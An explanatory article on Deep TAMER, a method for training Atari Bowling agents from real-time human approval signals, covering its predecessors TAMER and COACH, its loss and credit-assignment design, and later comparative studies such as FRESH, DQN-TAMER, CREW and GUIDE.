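# Deep TAMER and the training of game-playing agents from real-time human feedback

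## What problem was Deep TAMER meant to solve?

Deep TAMER is a machine-learning method that lets a person teach a computer program a task by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval as it goes. A deep neural network learns to predict these signals, and the program takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Deep TAMER*, which appeared online in September 2017 and at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in New Orleans in February 2018. Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their co-author, Peter Stone, is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and the Army had embedded Warnell in his group there. They tested the method on Bowling, an Atari 2600 game that the deep learning methods of the day played badly. With 15 minutes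 of feedback, most trainers produced an agent that bowled better than the trainers themselves.

### Learning from the score alone

The usual way to have a program learn such a game is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The program, called the agent, repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. In Bowling, Warnell and colleagues ran this cycle about twenty times a second. The state, which is the description of the situation that the agent receives, consisted of the two most recent screens, because a single screen would not show which way the ball was moving. Each screen was a greyscale image 160 pixels square, so a state contained 51,200 numbers. The agent could do nothing, move up, move down, or bowl. A player moves the bowler up or down to a starting position, releases the ball, and can then spin it towards one side once while it rolls. An agent's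 policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

The environment reward in the bowling game is the points scored for pins knocked down. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling, except that the game allows no extra balls after the tenth frame, so a perfect game is 270. The reward is sparse, with nearly every time step earning nothing. A ball takes a few seconds to reach the pins, so dozens of time steps pass before the score changes. The agent must then work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit, which might be standing in the right place or spinning the ball at the right moment to correct a poor throw. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the gap between action and reward grows.

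Deep reinforcement learning, which uses deep neural networks to choose actions or estimate their worth, had only recently begun to work from raw screen images. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the advance to 2013, when Mnih and colleagues reached human-level play on six Atari games from pixels. But Warnell and colleagues noted that these methods needed tens of millions of video frames to find good strategies, because an agent with no prior information about the task has to estimate a large number of network parameters. The standard training run, which *Counteractive RL* (2026) still uses alongside a shorter one, is 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play at the console's normal speed. A simulator can get through those frames much faster, but a physical robot cannot. Even large amounts of data did not produce good play in Bowling, where several deep methods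 scored between 35 and 70 after days of training.

Data needs have fallen considerably since then. According to *Learning to Play*, one system succeeded on 57 Atari games in 2020. Atari-100K, a benchmark now widely used, allows only 400,000 frames per game, which is less than two hours of play. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares current methods partly by how many games they play above human level within that limit. When Deep TAMER was proposed, the gap between how much play an agent needed and how much a person could sit through was much wider.

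### Judging without playing

A person playing the game Bowling knows within seconds that the ball should hit the pins. The agent doesn't, and Deep TAMER was meant to let a person teach it such things with little effort. There were other ways to do this. In learning from demonstration, a person performs the task and the agent imitates them. This can be fast, but it requires someone who can do the task, and the agent usually ends up performing only about as well as that person. In reward shaping, a person edits the reward function to make the task easier to learn, which requires some skill in machine learning.

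Judging a performance takes less skill than giving one. Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, the Army laboratory's own article about the work, gives the example of a basketball fan who cannot shoot a three-pointer but can still tell who shoots well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey that Warnell and Stone co-wrote, give the example of a sports coach whose comments help athletes who are far better than the coach. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, also suggested that judging takes less mental effort, though they offered this as intuition and did not measure it.

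Agents had learned from human approval before. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton, Stone and colleagues placed a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let users reward or punish its actions. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic or introducing two users to each other. Over five months in 2000 it collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. For the user who gave the most feedback, 594 rewards and punishments, the learned policy picked that user's favourite word game with probability 0.99. Yet the average reward fell over those months, because users' tastes changed and satisfied users saw no need to keep giving rewards.

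At the MIT Media Lab, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated cook to bake a cake by moving a slider between −1 and 1. *Sophie's Kitchen* reports that 17 of 18 participants succeeded. They used the slider to judge what the cook had done, but also to encourage what they thought it was about to do. Both projects passed the human's number to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as reward, and the kitchen agent added it to the reward from the environment.

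### TAMER

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Brad Knox developed it with Stone while he was Stone's doctoral student at Austin. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) treated the trainer's signal as a label on what the agent had just done. They assumed that the trainer has a hidden rule, the human reward function H, which assigns a number H(s, a) to every action a in every state s. The agent learns an estimate of this function, H-hat, from the signals it receives. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which the agent learns to predict labels from examples, and it does not use the environment reward. Knox and Stone used the game score only to grade the results. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement".

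The basic loop runs once per time step. The program collects any signal h the trainer has sent since the previous step. If there is one, the program subtracts the model's prediction for the recent action from h and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. If there is none, it does not change the model, since a silent trainer may have looked away or be content. It then computes H-hat(s, a) for each action available in the new state and takes the action with the largest value. As long as H-hat ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H, the agent behaves exactly as if it had H itself, even if the values differ in size.

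This way of choosing is myopic. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise a sum of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. TAMER keeps only the immediate term. In a supplement to the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone give instructions for converting an existing agent: set γ to zero, put h in place of the environment reward, and skip the update whenever h is zero.

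Setting γ to zero would not work if the reward were the score in Bowling, because moving the bowler into position earns no points. Knox and Stone expected it to work with human feedback because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences. A trainer who sees the bowler walk to a good spot can approve immediately, before the ball is released. The feedback already includes a forecast, so summing future signals is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER as treating feedback as something close to a value, a rating of an action that takes account of what should follow, whereas Cobot treated it as a reward. Credit assignment is also easier, because it covers only the short period just before the trainer pressed a key rather than the whole history of play.

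The argument fails if the trainer cannot foresee what an action will lead to, and Knox and Stone left open how to adapt TAMER to tasks where results are delayed or the trainer cannot see all of the agent's behaviour. They also suspected that H changes over time, because people raise their standards as an agent improves and expect more for the same praise. To handle this, they used models that keep updating as new signals arrive. They were less worried about exploration. A good trainer punishes an unwanted action until its predicted approval drops below that of some alternative, and the agent then tries the alternative without deliberate randomness. This works only for actions whose worth the trainer knows.

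### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone first tried the method on Tetris, where falling pieces must fill complete rows. Nine people trained agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no training in computer science. They pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, more than once if they felt strongly. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone set this beside published figures for programs that learned without a trainer:

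| Method | Mean lines at game 3 | Mean lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The comparison is loose, but the differences in early speed and final performance are large enough that this hardly matters. The best program cleared nearly nine thousand times as many lines as the TAMER agent. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone doubted that the trainers were the main limit. Some of the far stronger programs used the same description of the board and the same kind of model, so Knox and Stone attributed TAMER's low final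 performance either to updating its model in small fixed steps or to the model being too simple to represent a reward function.

Mountain Car required much faster decisions. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions, so the program spread each feedback signal over the steps shortly before it. Nineteen people trained agents, and Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One version was tuned for results after 3 attempts and the other for results after 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for five attempts, after which the second caught up. Agents from the best five trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while agents from the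 worst five did somewhat worse than the Sarsa version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### What TAMER could not handle

In both tasks, a programmer had done part of the work before training began. The Tetris agent received 22 numbers, or features, rather than a picture of the board. These included the height of each column and the count of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them), and the agent judged a move by how it would change them. A subroutine listed the legal resting places for each piece, so the agent never had to steer one. H-hat was a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

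A linear model is enough when the features are well chosen. More holes are bad in almost any Tetris position, so one negative weight captures most of what a trainer thinks about them. A bright pixel halfway down a bowling lane may be the ball, but no fixed weight on that pixel can express whether the ball is well placed. That depends on where the ball is heading and which pins still stand, and this information is in other pixels. When Warnell and colleagues ran the original TAMER on Bowling from the screen, it learned nothing useful in the time allowed, and they blamed the linear model. Knox and Stone had named multi-layer neural networks as a possible replacement in 2009, but work on TAMER had continued to use small, hand-built descriptions of the state.

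Hand-made features were also poorly suited to the Army's intended use. Conant reports that the laboratory's researchers expected soldiers and autonomous machines to work together and to end up in surroundings their training had not prepared them for, for instance during search and rescue. Warnell wanted soldiers to be able to teach the machine on the spot. He told Conant that TAMER "implicitly requires an expert programmer", and a unit in the field is unlikely to have one to write new features for each new place. Lawhern added that people cannot teach a machine constantly, so the method also had to work with little feedback. Atari Bowling was a sensible first test because the game's screen, like a robot's camera, supplies pixels. It was also a forgiving one, since the lane looks the same in every game and a bad throw does no damage.

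## How does Deep TAMER learn from a trainer's signals?

Deep TAMER keeps TAMER's basic loop but changes the model that predicts the trainer's feedback and the way the program fits that model to the signals. In Bowling, the loop that Warnell and colleagues designed runs about 20 times a second:

1. The agent observes the state.
2. It computes H-hat for each of the four actions and takes the action with the highest value.
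3. The program stores the state, the action, and the times at which the step began and ended.
4. If the trainer has sent a new signal, the program pairs it with every recent step it might refer to. It adds these pairs to the feedback replay buffer, a store of past signals, and immediately updates the network on them.
5. On every tenth step, the program also draws a batch of pairs from the buffer and updates the network on those.

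Each update is a step of stochastic gradient descent, which shifts every adjustable weight in the network slightly to reduce the prediction error on the batch.

### Which steps does a signal refer to?

When a trainer presses a key after a good throw, the program cannot tell whether the approval is for the bowler's position, the release or the spin. It therefore gives each candidate step a weight w, its estimate of the probability that the trainer meant that step, and multiplies the squared prediction error by it:

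loss = w × (H-hat(s, a) − h)²

To compute w, the program needs an assumption about how long trainers take to respond. This takes the form of a probability density f over delays. If a step began at time b and ended at time e, and the signal arrived at time T, then

w = ∫ f(u) du, from u = T − e to u = T − b.

Knox and Stone used the same integral in TAMER. They always set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because measurements of human response times suggested that people don't react faster than that. Warnell and colleagues chose a uniform distribution of delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. A step in Bowling lasts 0.05 seconds and the range is 3.8 seconds long, so one signal covers about 76 steps, each with a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013.

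Knox and Stone illustrated the integral with a different curve, the Gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution. If 0.28 is the scale, its density is u·e^(−u/0.28)/0.28², which peaks at a delay of about 0.3 seconds and then falls quickly. If a trainer waits for the pins to fall and then praises a throw made 3 seconds earlier, the throw gets a weight of about 0.00004 under the Gamma distribution, about 1/300 of its weight under the uniform one. About 87% of the credit goes to the last second before the praise, when the ball was already well down the lane.

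The uniform distribution does not model reaction times realistically. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. But in Bowling, the trainer may be responding to the pins falling, seconds after the action that deserves the credit. A four-second window covers both the reaction time and the roll of the ball. It also makes the method less dependent on the trainer's foresight, because a trainer who cannot recognize a good throw at release can wait for the result.

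Even a rough assumption about the delay in a trainer's feedback is much better than none. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback could do harm when an algorithm treated late signals as immediate. A method that modelled the delay succeeded even when it assumed the wrong distribution.

The wide window does blur the feedback. Trainers sent a signal about every 25 steps, so a typical step falls within the windows of about three signals, which may disagree. If the network could set its prediction for each state and action independently, minimising the loss would make that prediction a weighted average of the signals that followed:

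H-hat(s, a) = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

An irrelevant step shortly before a strike therefore gets as much praise as the throw itself. The method relies on repetition to distinguish the two. Praise repeatedly follows good throws, but an irrelevant step is sometimes followed by praise and sometimes by criticism, so its average feedback ends up somewhere in the middle.

### Fitting each step separately

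TAMER used the same kind of weights but fitted them differently. It added up the weighted predictions for all the steps in the window and compared the total with the signal. Deep TAMER compares each step's prediction with the signal separately:

| Method | Loss for one signal h |
|---|---|
| TAMER | (h − Σ wᵢ H-hat(sᵢ, aᵢ))² |
| Deep TAMER | Σ wᵢ (H-hat(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h)² |

In an example window of two steps, each step has weight 0.5, the signal is +1, and the current predictions are 2 and 0. TAMER's weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. This matches the signal, so the loss is zero and the model does not change. Deep TAMER's loss is 0.5 × (2 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0 − 1)² = 1, and its update moves both predictions towards 1.

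Knox and Stone assumed that each of a trainer's signals was meant for a single step. Alex Tsolovikos (2021), in slides on Deep TAMER for a robot learning course at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the same intuition as the reason for the change, but it does not distinguish the two methods. Knox and Stone's weighted sum is the average signal to expect when it is uncertain which step the trainer meant. With enough varied examples, TAMER's loss can teach the model that one step was excellent and its neighbour worthless, whereas Deep TAMER's loss tends to smooth out that difference. TAMER's weakness is that a single signal does not determine how to divide the credit between steps, since predictions of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all fit equally well.

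This hardly mattered in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone spread credit over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, or only two or three steps. In Bowling, 76 steps share each signal, and a neural network's predictions for those steps could add up to the signal in many ways. The original TAMER failed on Bowling, but it also used a linear model, so its failure doesn't show which loss is better.

### A small trainable network

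About a thousand signals in 15 minutes is very little data for a deep network, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of the network before the trainer gave any signals. The front part, or encoder, is a convolutional network, a type suited to images, with 76,035 parameters. It compresses the two 160-by-160 screens into 100 numbers. They trained it with a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the screens from those 100 numbers. They adjusted both networks to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. This arrangement, called an autoencoder, needs no human labels. The training screens came from an agent playing at random in a simulator. Warnell and colleagues then froze the encoder, so the trainer's signals never alter it.

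The part that learns from the trainer takes the 100 numbers as input and has two layers of 16 units, followed by one output for each of the four actions. Counting one bias per unit, that makes

(100 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 4 + 4) = 1,956

adjustable numbers, or about 2.5% of the total. The trainer doesn't have to teach the agent to see, only to judge what the encoder has already summarised.

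The 15 minutes of training don't include the earlier training of the encoder, which needs a simulator or another source of images. The encoder's objective also counts every pixel equally, so an autoencoder can lose a ball only a few pixels wide with little penalty, even when the ball is the one object that matters. In Bowling, the encoder evidently kept enough information. Random play also has to produce the kinds of screen that the agent will see later, which is easy when the lane always looks the same but harder in a game where only a skilled player reaches new scenes.

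### The feedback replay buffer

If the trainer gives a signal about every 25 steps, an agent that learned only from new signals would make about four updates per 100 steps. Learning from the buffer as well adds ten more, or 1,800 over a 15-minute session of 18,000 steps. These extra updates continue while the trainer is silent.

The buffer also provides better batches. A single new signal provides about 76 similar screens, all with the same target. For a buffer update, the program draws several past signals and includes every step paired with each. The batch can then contain both praised and criticised throws, which lets the network learn what distinguishes them. Warnell and colleagues also kept the immediate update so that each signal would affect the agent's behaviour at once.

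Deep TAMER puts no limit on the size of the buffer that stores the trainer's signals, so a signal from the first minute can still shape the network in the fifteenth. This is sensible if the human reward function H is fixed, since an old signal is then as good a sample of it as a new one.

### Does a trainer follow a fixed rule?

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

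The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly on its first two walks. On the third walk every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. The researchers then compared ratings of the first step of that walk:

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
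|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: safe but roundabout | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18.0 |

The step was the same in all three conditions, so a fixed H would have produced similar ratings. Instead, people tended to reward the step when the dog had been bad and punish it when the dog had been alright or good. Ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other.

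MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward, which equals the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

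Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. A trainer who followed the advantage function would therefore praise the middle action at first and punish it later. Praise for the best action would also fade, because its advantage shrinks toward zero as the agent picks it more often. No fixed function of state and action can reproduce either change.

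The dog study is stronger evidence against a fixed H than for the advantage function. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but trainers rated the alright dog clearly below zero for doing this. They seem to have compared it partly with the ideal route, as TAMER assumes. Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER's feedback as the value of an action under the trainer's ideal policy, which stays the same however the agent behaves. The participants also knew the dog's supposed ability in advance and rated every step, whereas a trainer in Bowling watches a continuous game and chooses when to respond.

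### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the advantage idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. It has no model of the trainer. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, and a signal f changes the policy's weights θ directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a small step size and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so any positive signal, however weak, raises its probability and any negative one lowers it. In TAMER, weak praise can do the reverse. If the model predicts strong praise for an action and the trainer gives a little, the prediction falls, possibly below that of another action.

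The researchers produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained a TAMER agent with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. The robot correctly stayed still when it was shown both objects. The researchers then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward.

They also taught the robot five behaviours, such as following the ball. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. In one, it forgot how to approach the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other, the trainer used the ball as a lure and then rewarded a long sequence of actions at once, which TAMER's short credit window does not allow. This second failure is weak evidence about whether H is fixed. A single co-author did the training. The TAMER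 agent used a linear model with hand-made features, so the trial did not test Deep TAMER.

COACH provably reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the trainer's signals match the advantage function on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that spreads each signal over earlier steps. The advantage averages zero over the actions a policy chooses, so feedback on later steps adds no systematic error to the credit for earlier ones. Real trainers may not meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues point out that some trainers mostly reward, some mostly punish and some hardly respond, and that instructions can change what a trainer's silence means.

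Knox and Stone expected H to drift, though they had not tested this, so they chose incremental updates, which can follow a trainer whose standards rise slowly. But these updates don't prevent the TurtleBot failure, because a model that closely tracks fading praise for a correct action may come to prefer a worse one. If the trainer stops responding, this does no harm, because TAMER and Deep TAMER do not treat silence as a rating of zero.

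Deep TAMER's unlimited buffer makes it slower to adapt than TAMER. At a steady rate of feedback, signals from the last three minutes of a 15-minute session make up a fifth of the buffer, and most of the rest were given when the agent played worse. Keeping old praise should offer some protection against unlearning, but it also keeps ratings based on outdated standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) accounts for changing standards by comparing a trainer's ratings only within short stretches of time.

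### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave COACH a deep network and compared it with Deep TAMER. Their method, Deep COACH, uses much of Deep TAMER's design, including a replay buffer and a frozen encoder trained on random play. They tested both methods in a square room in Minecraft, where the agent saw colour images and could move forward, turn left or turn right. In Goal Navigation, it had to reach a gold block in the middle of the room. In Perimeter Patrol, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge.

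Two authors acted as trainers, with the game slowed to four actions a second. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals. Warnell and colleagues had reported about 1,000 signals per session, but on a different task that ran five times as fast, so the totals are not comparable.

On Goal Navigation, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached the block consistently after a few attempts, though Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed. The two differed more on Perimeter Patrol. Deep COACH circled the room with occasional lapses and nearly always recovered from them. Deep TAMER stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It also got stuck turning left and right, which Arumugam and colleagues traced to the overlapping credit windows of successive signals, which assigned conflicting feedback to the two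 turns.

These results favour Deep COACH, but they do not isolate the effect of its assumption about feedback. Its trainers knew how the algorithm worked, they ran only three to five trials per task, and the tuning was informal. Deep COACH also included a strong penalty for becoming too certain of any action, so a few signals could change its choice. That alone could explain why it responded faster than Deep TAMER. The original COACH, which makes the same assumption but uses a linear model and has no such penalty, did worse than Deep TAMER on Goal Navigation and sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of the feedback.

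## What did the Bowling experiment show, and have later tests borne it out?

Warnell and colleagues had nine people train the Bowling agent. Each trainer first played two full games, which introduced them to the game and gave a score to compare with the agent's. They then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it for 15 minutes. Nine more trainers followed the same procedure with the original TAMER.

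For comparison, Warnell and colleagues ran two deep reinforcement learning methods that learn from the game score. Double DQN estimates the future reward of each action from stored play, while A3C runs many copies of the game at once (16 here) and adjusts the policy directly. They also took scores from earlier publications for the best previous method on Bowling (a deep network that Hester and colleagues had trained with the help of human demonstrations) and for a professional game tester whom Mnih and colleagues had used as a human benchmark in 2015.

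The average Deep TAMER agent overtook its trainers after about 7 minutes and the professional after 15. It also beat the network trained on demonstrations. TAMER, Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues plotted these results without giving final scores, but *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) puts Deep TAMER's average at around 180 and the professional's at about 150.

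The paper is inconsistent about how the agents compared with their individual trainers. Six of the nine agents outplayed their trainers according to the text, but all nine matched or beat their trainers' scores according to a caption. Both can be true only if the other three agents tied with their trainers. The agents' scores also fluctuated during training, so the count could depend on when one compares them.

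The trainers' scores were not hard to beat. Each trainer played only two games, before spending 25 minutes watching an agent bowl, and did not play again afterwards. The professional's score is a better standard, though the average agent passed it only at the end of the session. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, took the result as confirmation that a trainer's own skill does not limit the agent's performance. That seems right for Bowling, where an agent that has learned a good throw can repeat it in every frame.

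### Why Bowling suits a myopic learner

Of the 18,000 steps in a session, only the few that set the bowler's position, the release and the spin matter much. The result is visible within seconds, and Warnell and colleagues found that feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin it referred to. A bad frame does not make the next one harder, because the pins are set up again. An agent that seeks only immediate approval therefore loses little, since Bowling hardly ever requires a move that looks bad at first but helps much later.

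The game is much less convenient for an agent that learns from the score. Xiao and colleagues point out that when a player knocks down all the pins in one turn, the game does not award the points until the end of the next turn, so the best possible throw earns nothing at the time and the throw after it appears to earn the reward. Deep Q-learning methods of the period also usually capped each reward at 1, so knocking down nine pins counted no more than knocking down one. A trainer avoids both problems because they can press the approval key as soon as they see ten pins fall, and can make the approval as strong as they like.

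Part of Deep TAMER's advantage over Double DQN and A3C may therefore come from how Atari Bowling awards points. A trainer's feedback would add less in a game that scored each throw promptly and in full.

### What the experiment left untested

Deep TAMER differed from TAMER in several ways, including the pre-trained encoder, the loss and the replay buffer, and Warnell and colleagues did not test any of these separately. The only design choice they varied was the assumed distribution of feedback delays, and a uniform distribution did better than a Gamma distribution.

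The comparison with TAMER was especially lopsided. The TAMER baseline learned a separate set of linear weights for each action directly from the 51,200 pixels, so it had to fit about 204,800 weights from the trainer's signals, while Deep TAMER fitted only 1,956. A linear model that used the encoder's 100 numbers would have needed only about 400. Testing such a model would have shown whether Deep TAMER needed a deep model of the trainer's judgement or only a compact description of the screen.

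Training the encoder beforehand also gave Deep TAMER a head start on Double DQN and A3C, which had to learn to interpret the screen during the same 15 minutes. This matters little for the comparison of final scores, because Double DQN and A3C still play Bowling badly after 50 to 100 million steps, but it matters more for the claim about speed. Warnell and colleagues wrote that Deep TAMER needs "just a few thousand time steps" of interaction, but it took 8,400 steps (7 minutes) to pass the trainers, and a full session has 18,000.

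The experiment covered one game, Bowling, and did not include a search for better settings, because data from human trainers are hard to collect in quantity. Each trainer had only one recorded session, so the results don't show how much of the variation between agents came from the trainers and how much from chance. The large gap between Deep TAMER and TAMER is convincing despite the small sample, but the experiment gives much less reason to expect the same success on another task.

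### Combining feedback with the score

*DQN-TAMER* describes an agent that uses the environment reward as well as human feedback. It trains one network to predict human feedback, as Deep TAMER does, and another to estimate future environment reward, which it writes Q-hat. It then takes the action with the largest value of

α_q × Q-hat(s, a) + α_h × H-hat(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but the program multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so α_h falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. The trainer guides the agent's early exploration, and the environment reward gradually becomes the main influence.

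The researchers compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER and an ordinary deep Q-network on two small grid tasks: Maze, where the agent had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, and Taxi, where it had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the environment reward.

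These tests used a simulated trainer, a program that approved any move that brought the agent closer to its target and disapproved of all others. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) questions whether such feedback represents real people, who tend to be more positive and whose standards change. The simulated trainer also ignored walls when measuring distance, so it could approve a step into a dead end. This is a problem for Deep TAMER because TAMER's myopic rule relies on trainers who look ahead, which this program could not do. The experiment shows what happens to Deep TAMER when the feedback runs out, but it is a poor guide to how well the method works with an attentive person.

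FRESH also combines human feedback with the environment reward, and Xiao and colleagues tested it on Atari Bowling with a human operator. The operator reviewed recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, and marked actions and states as good or bad. They could also say they were unsure or skip the rest of a recording. A group of networks learned to predict these judgements. When their predictions agreed closely enough, the program added a small bonus to the environment reward for actions and states predicted to be good. A Double DQN agent learned from the total.

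FRESH averaged 187 over five runs, against 70.5 for Double DQN without human feedback. Its lead over Deep TAMER's figure of around 180 means little, because Xiao and colleagues quoted that figure and did not run Deep TAMER themselves. In their other tests, feedback on actions alone worked almost as well as feedback on both actions and states, while feedback on states alone was not enough. This supports Deep TAMER's choice to learn about actions. Xiao and colleagues also tried Skiing, where the game gives the number of gates passed only at the end. There FRESH matched a human expert and beat a policy that followed the feedback networks alone, so the environment reward added something that the operator's feedback had not.

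### Tests with fifty trainers

Two studies from Duke University tested a version of Deep TAMER with many more people. Each recruited 50 trainers. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) introduced a software platform for experiments in which people and AI agents work together, and used it to compare Deep TAMER with reinforcement learning. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the same platform to test a new method.

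The tasks had continuous actions, such as any position along a line, so the agent could not score every action and choose the best. The researchers therefore built continuous Deep TAMER, which uses two networks. One predicts the trainer's feedback for a state and action, as H-hat does. The other, the actor, learns to output actions for which the first network predicts high feedback. Like the original, the method is myopic, but it uses a different encoder and a newer optimiser, so its results don't apply exactly to the original.

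Both studies used three tasks:

- In a modified Bowling, the agent chooses three numbers for each ball: the starting position, how far the ball rolls before it turns, and the direction of the turn. The reward after each roll is the number of pins hit.
- In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze for a chest. It sees only the areas it has explored, and it has 15 seconds.
- In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a moving opponent in a similar maze.

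The CREW study compared continuous Deep TAMER with DDPG and SAC, two reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the environment reward for the same length of time. The researchers tested the 50 human trainers' reflexes and spatial reasoning and analyzed the 15 highest scorers separately. In Bowling, after 5 minutes of training, these 15 trainers' agents scored about 10 points more than the reinforcement learning agents. Their agents also learned faster in Find Treasure but did no better in Hide-and-Seek. The researchers drew similar conclusions for all 50 trainers and wrote that the method had difficulty scaling to more complex tasks.

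The 10-point lead in Bowling is not strong evidence, because the researchers scored each saved agent on one game of ten rolls. Continuous Deep TAMER also made an average of 1,358 network updates in that task, while DDPG and SAC made 600 each.

GUIDE, the new method, lets the trainer rate every step by moving a mouse over a scale, whereas users of continuous Deep TAMER click "positive" or "negative". It adds the ratings to the environment reward and trains a DDPG agent on the sum. A separate network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings and supplies them after 10 minutes, so training can continue without the trainer.

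| Task | GUIDE compared with continuous Deep TAMER |
|---|---|
| Modified Bowling | About the same |
| Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, all 50 trainers | Success rate up to 40 percentage points higher |
| Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, top 15 trainers | Success rate up to 50 percentage points higher |

The comparison is uneven because GUIDE also learned from the environment reward, which continuous Deep TAMER never used. GUIDE received richer feedback too, and took future rewards into account, but the study does not show how much each difference contributed. The comparison with DDPG alone, which had the same environment reward, is a fairer test of the trainer's contribution. GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's.

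On the modified Bowling, DDPG did about as well as both methods that used human feedback. This is consistent with the result of Warnell and colleagues, because the new version removes most of what made the Atari game hard to learn from its score. Each ball is a single decision, and its points arrive immediately.

The maze tasks are a more serious challenge to Deep TAMER. The mazes vary, so the agent cannot rely on the scene looking the same. In Find Treasure, a trainer who cannot see the unexplored part of the maze cannot tell whether a turn leads towards the chest, and in Hide-and-Seek the target keeps moving. Knox and Stone's assumption that the trainer can foresee where an action will lead therefore holds less well in these tasks, although the researchers did not test whether this caused the poor results.

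### Atari Bowling without a trainer

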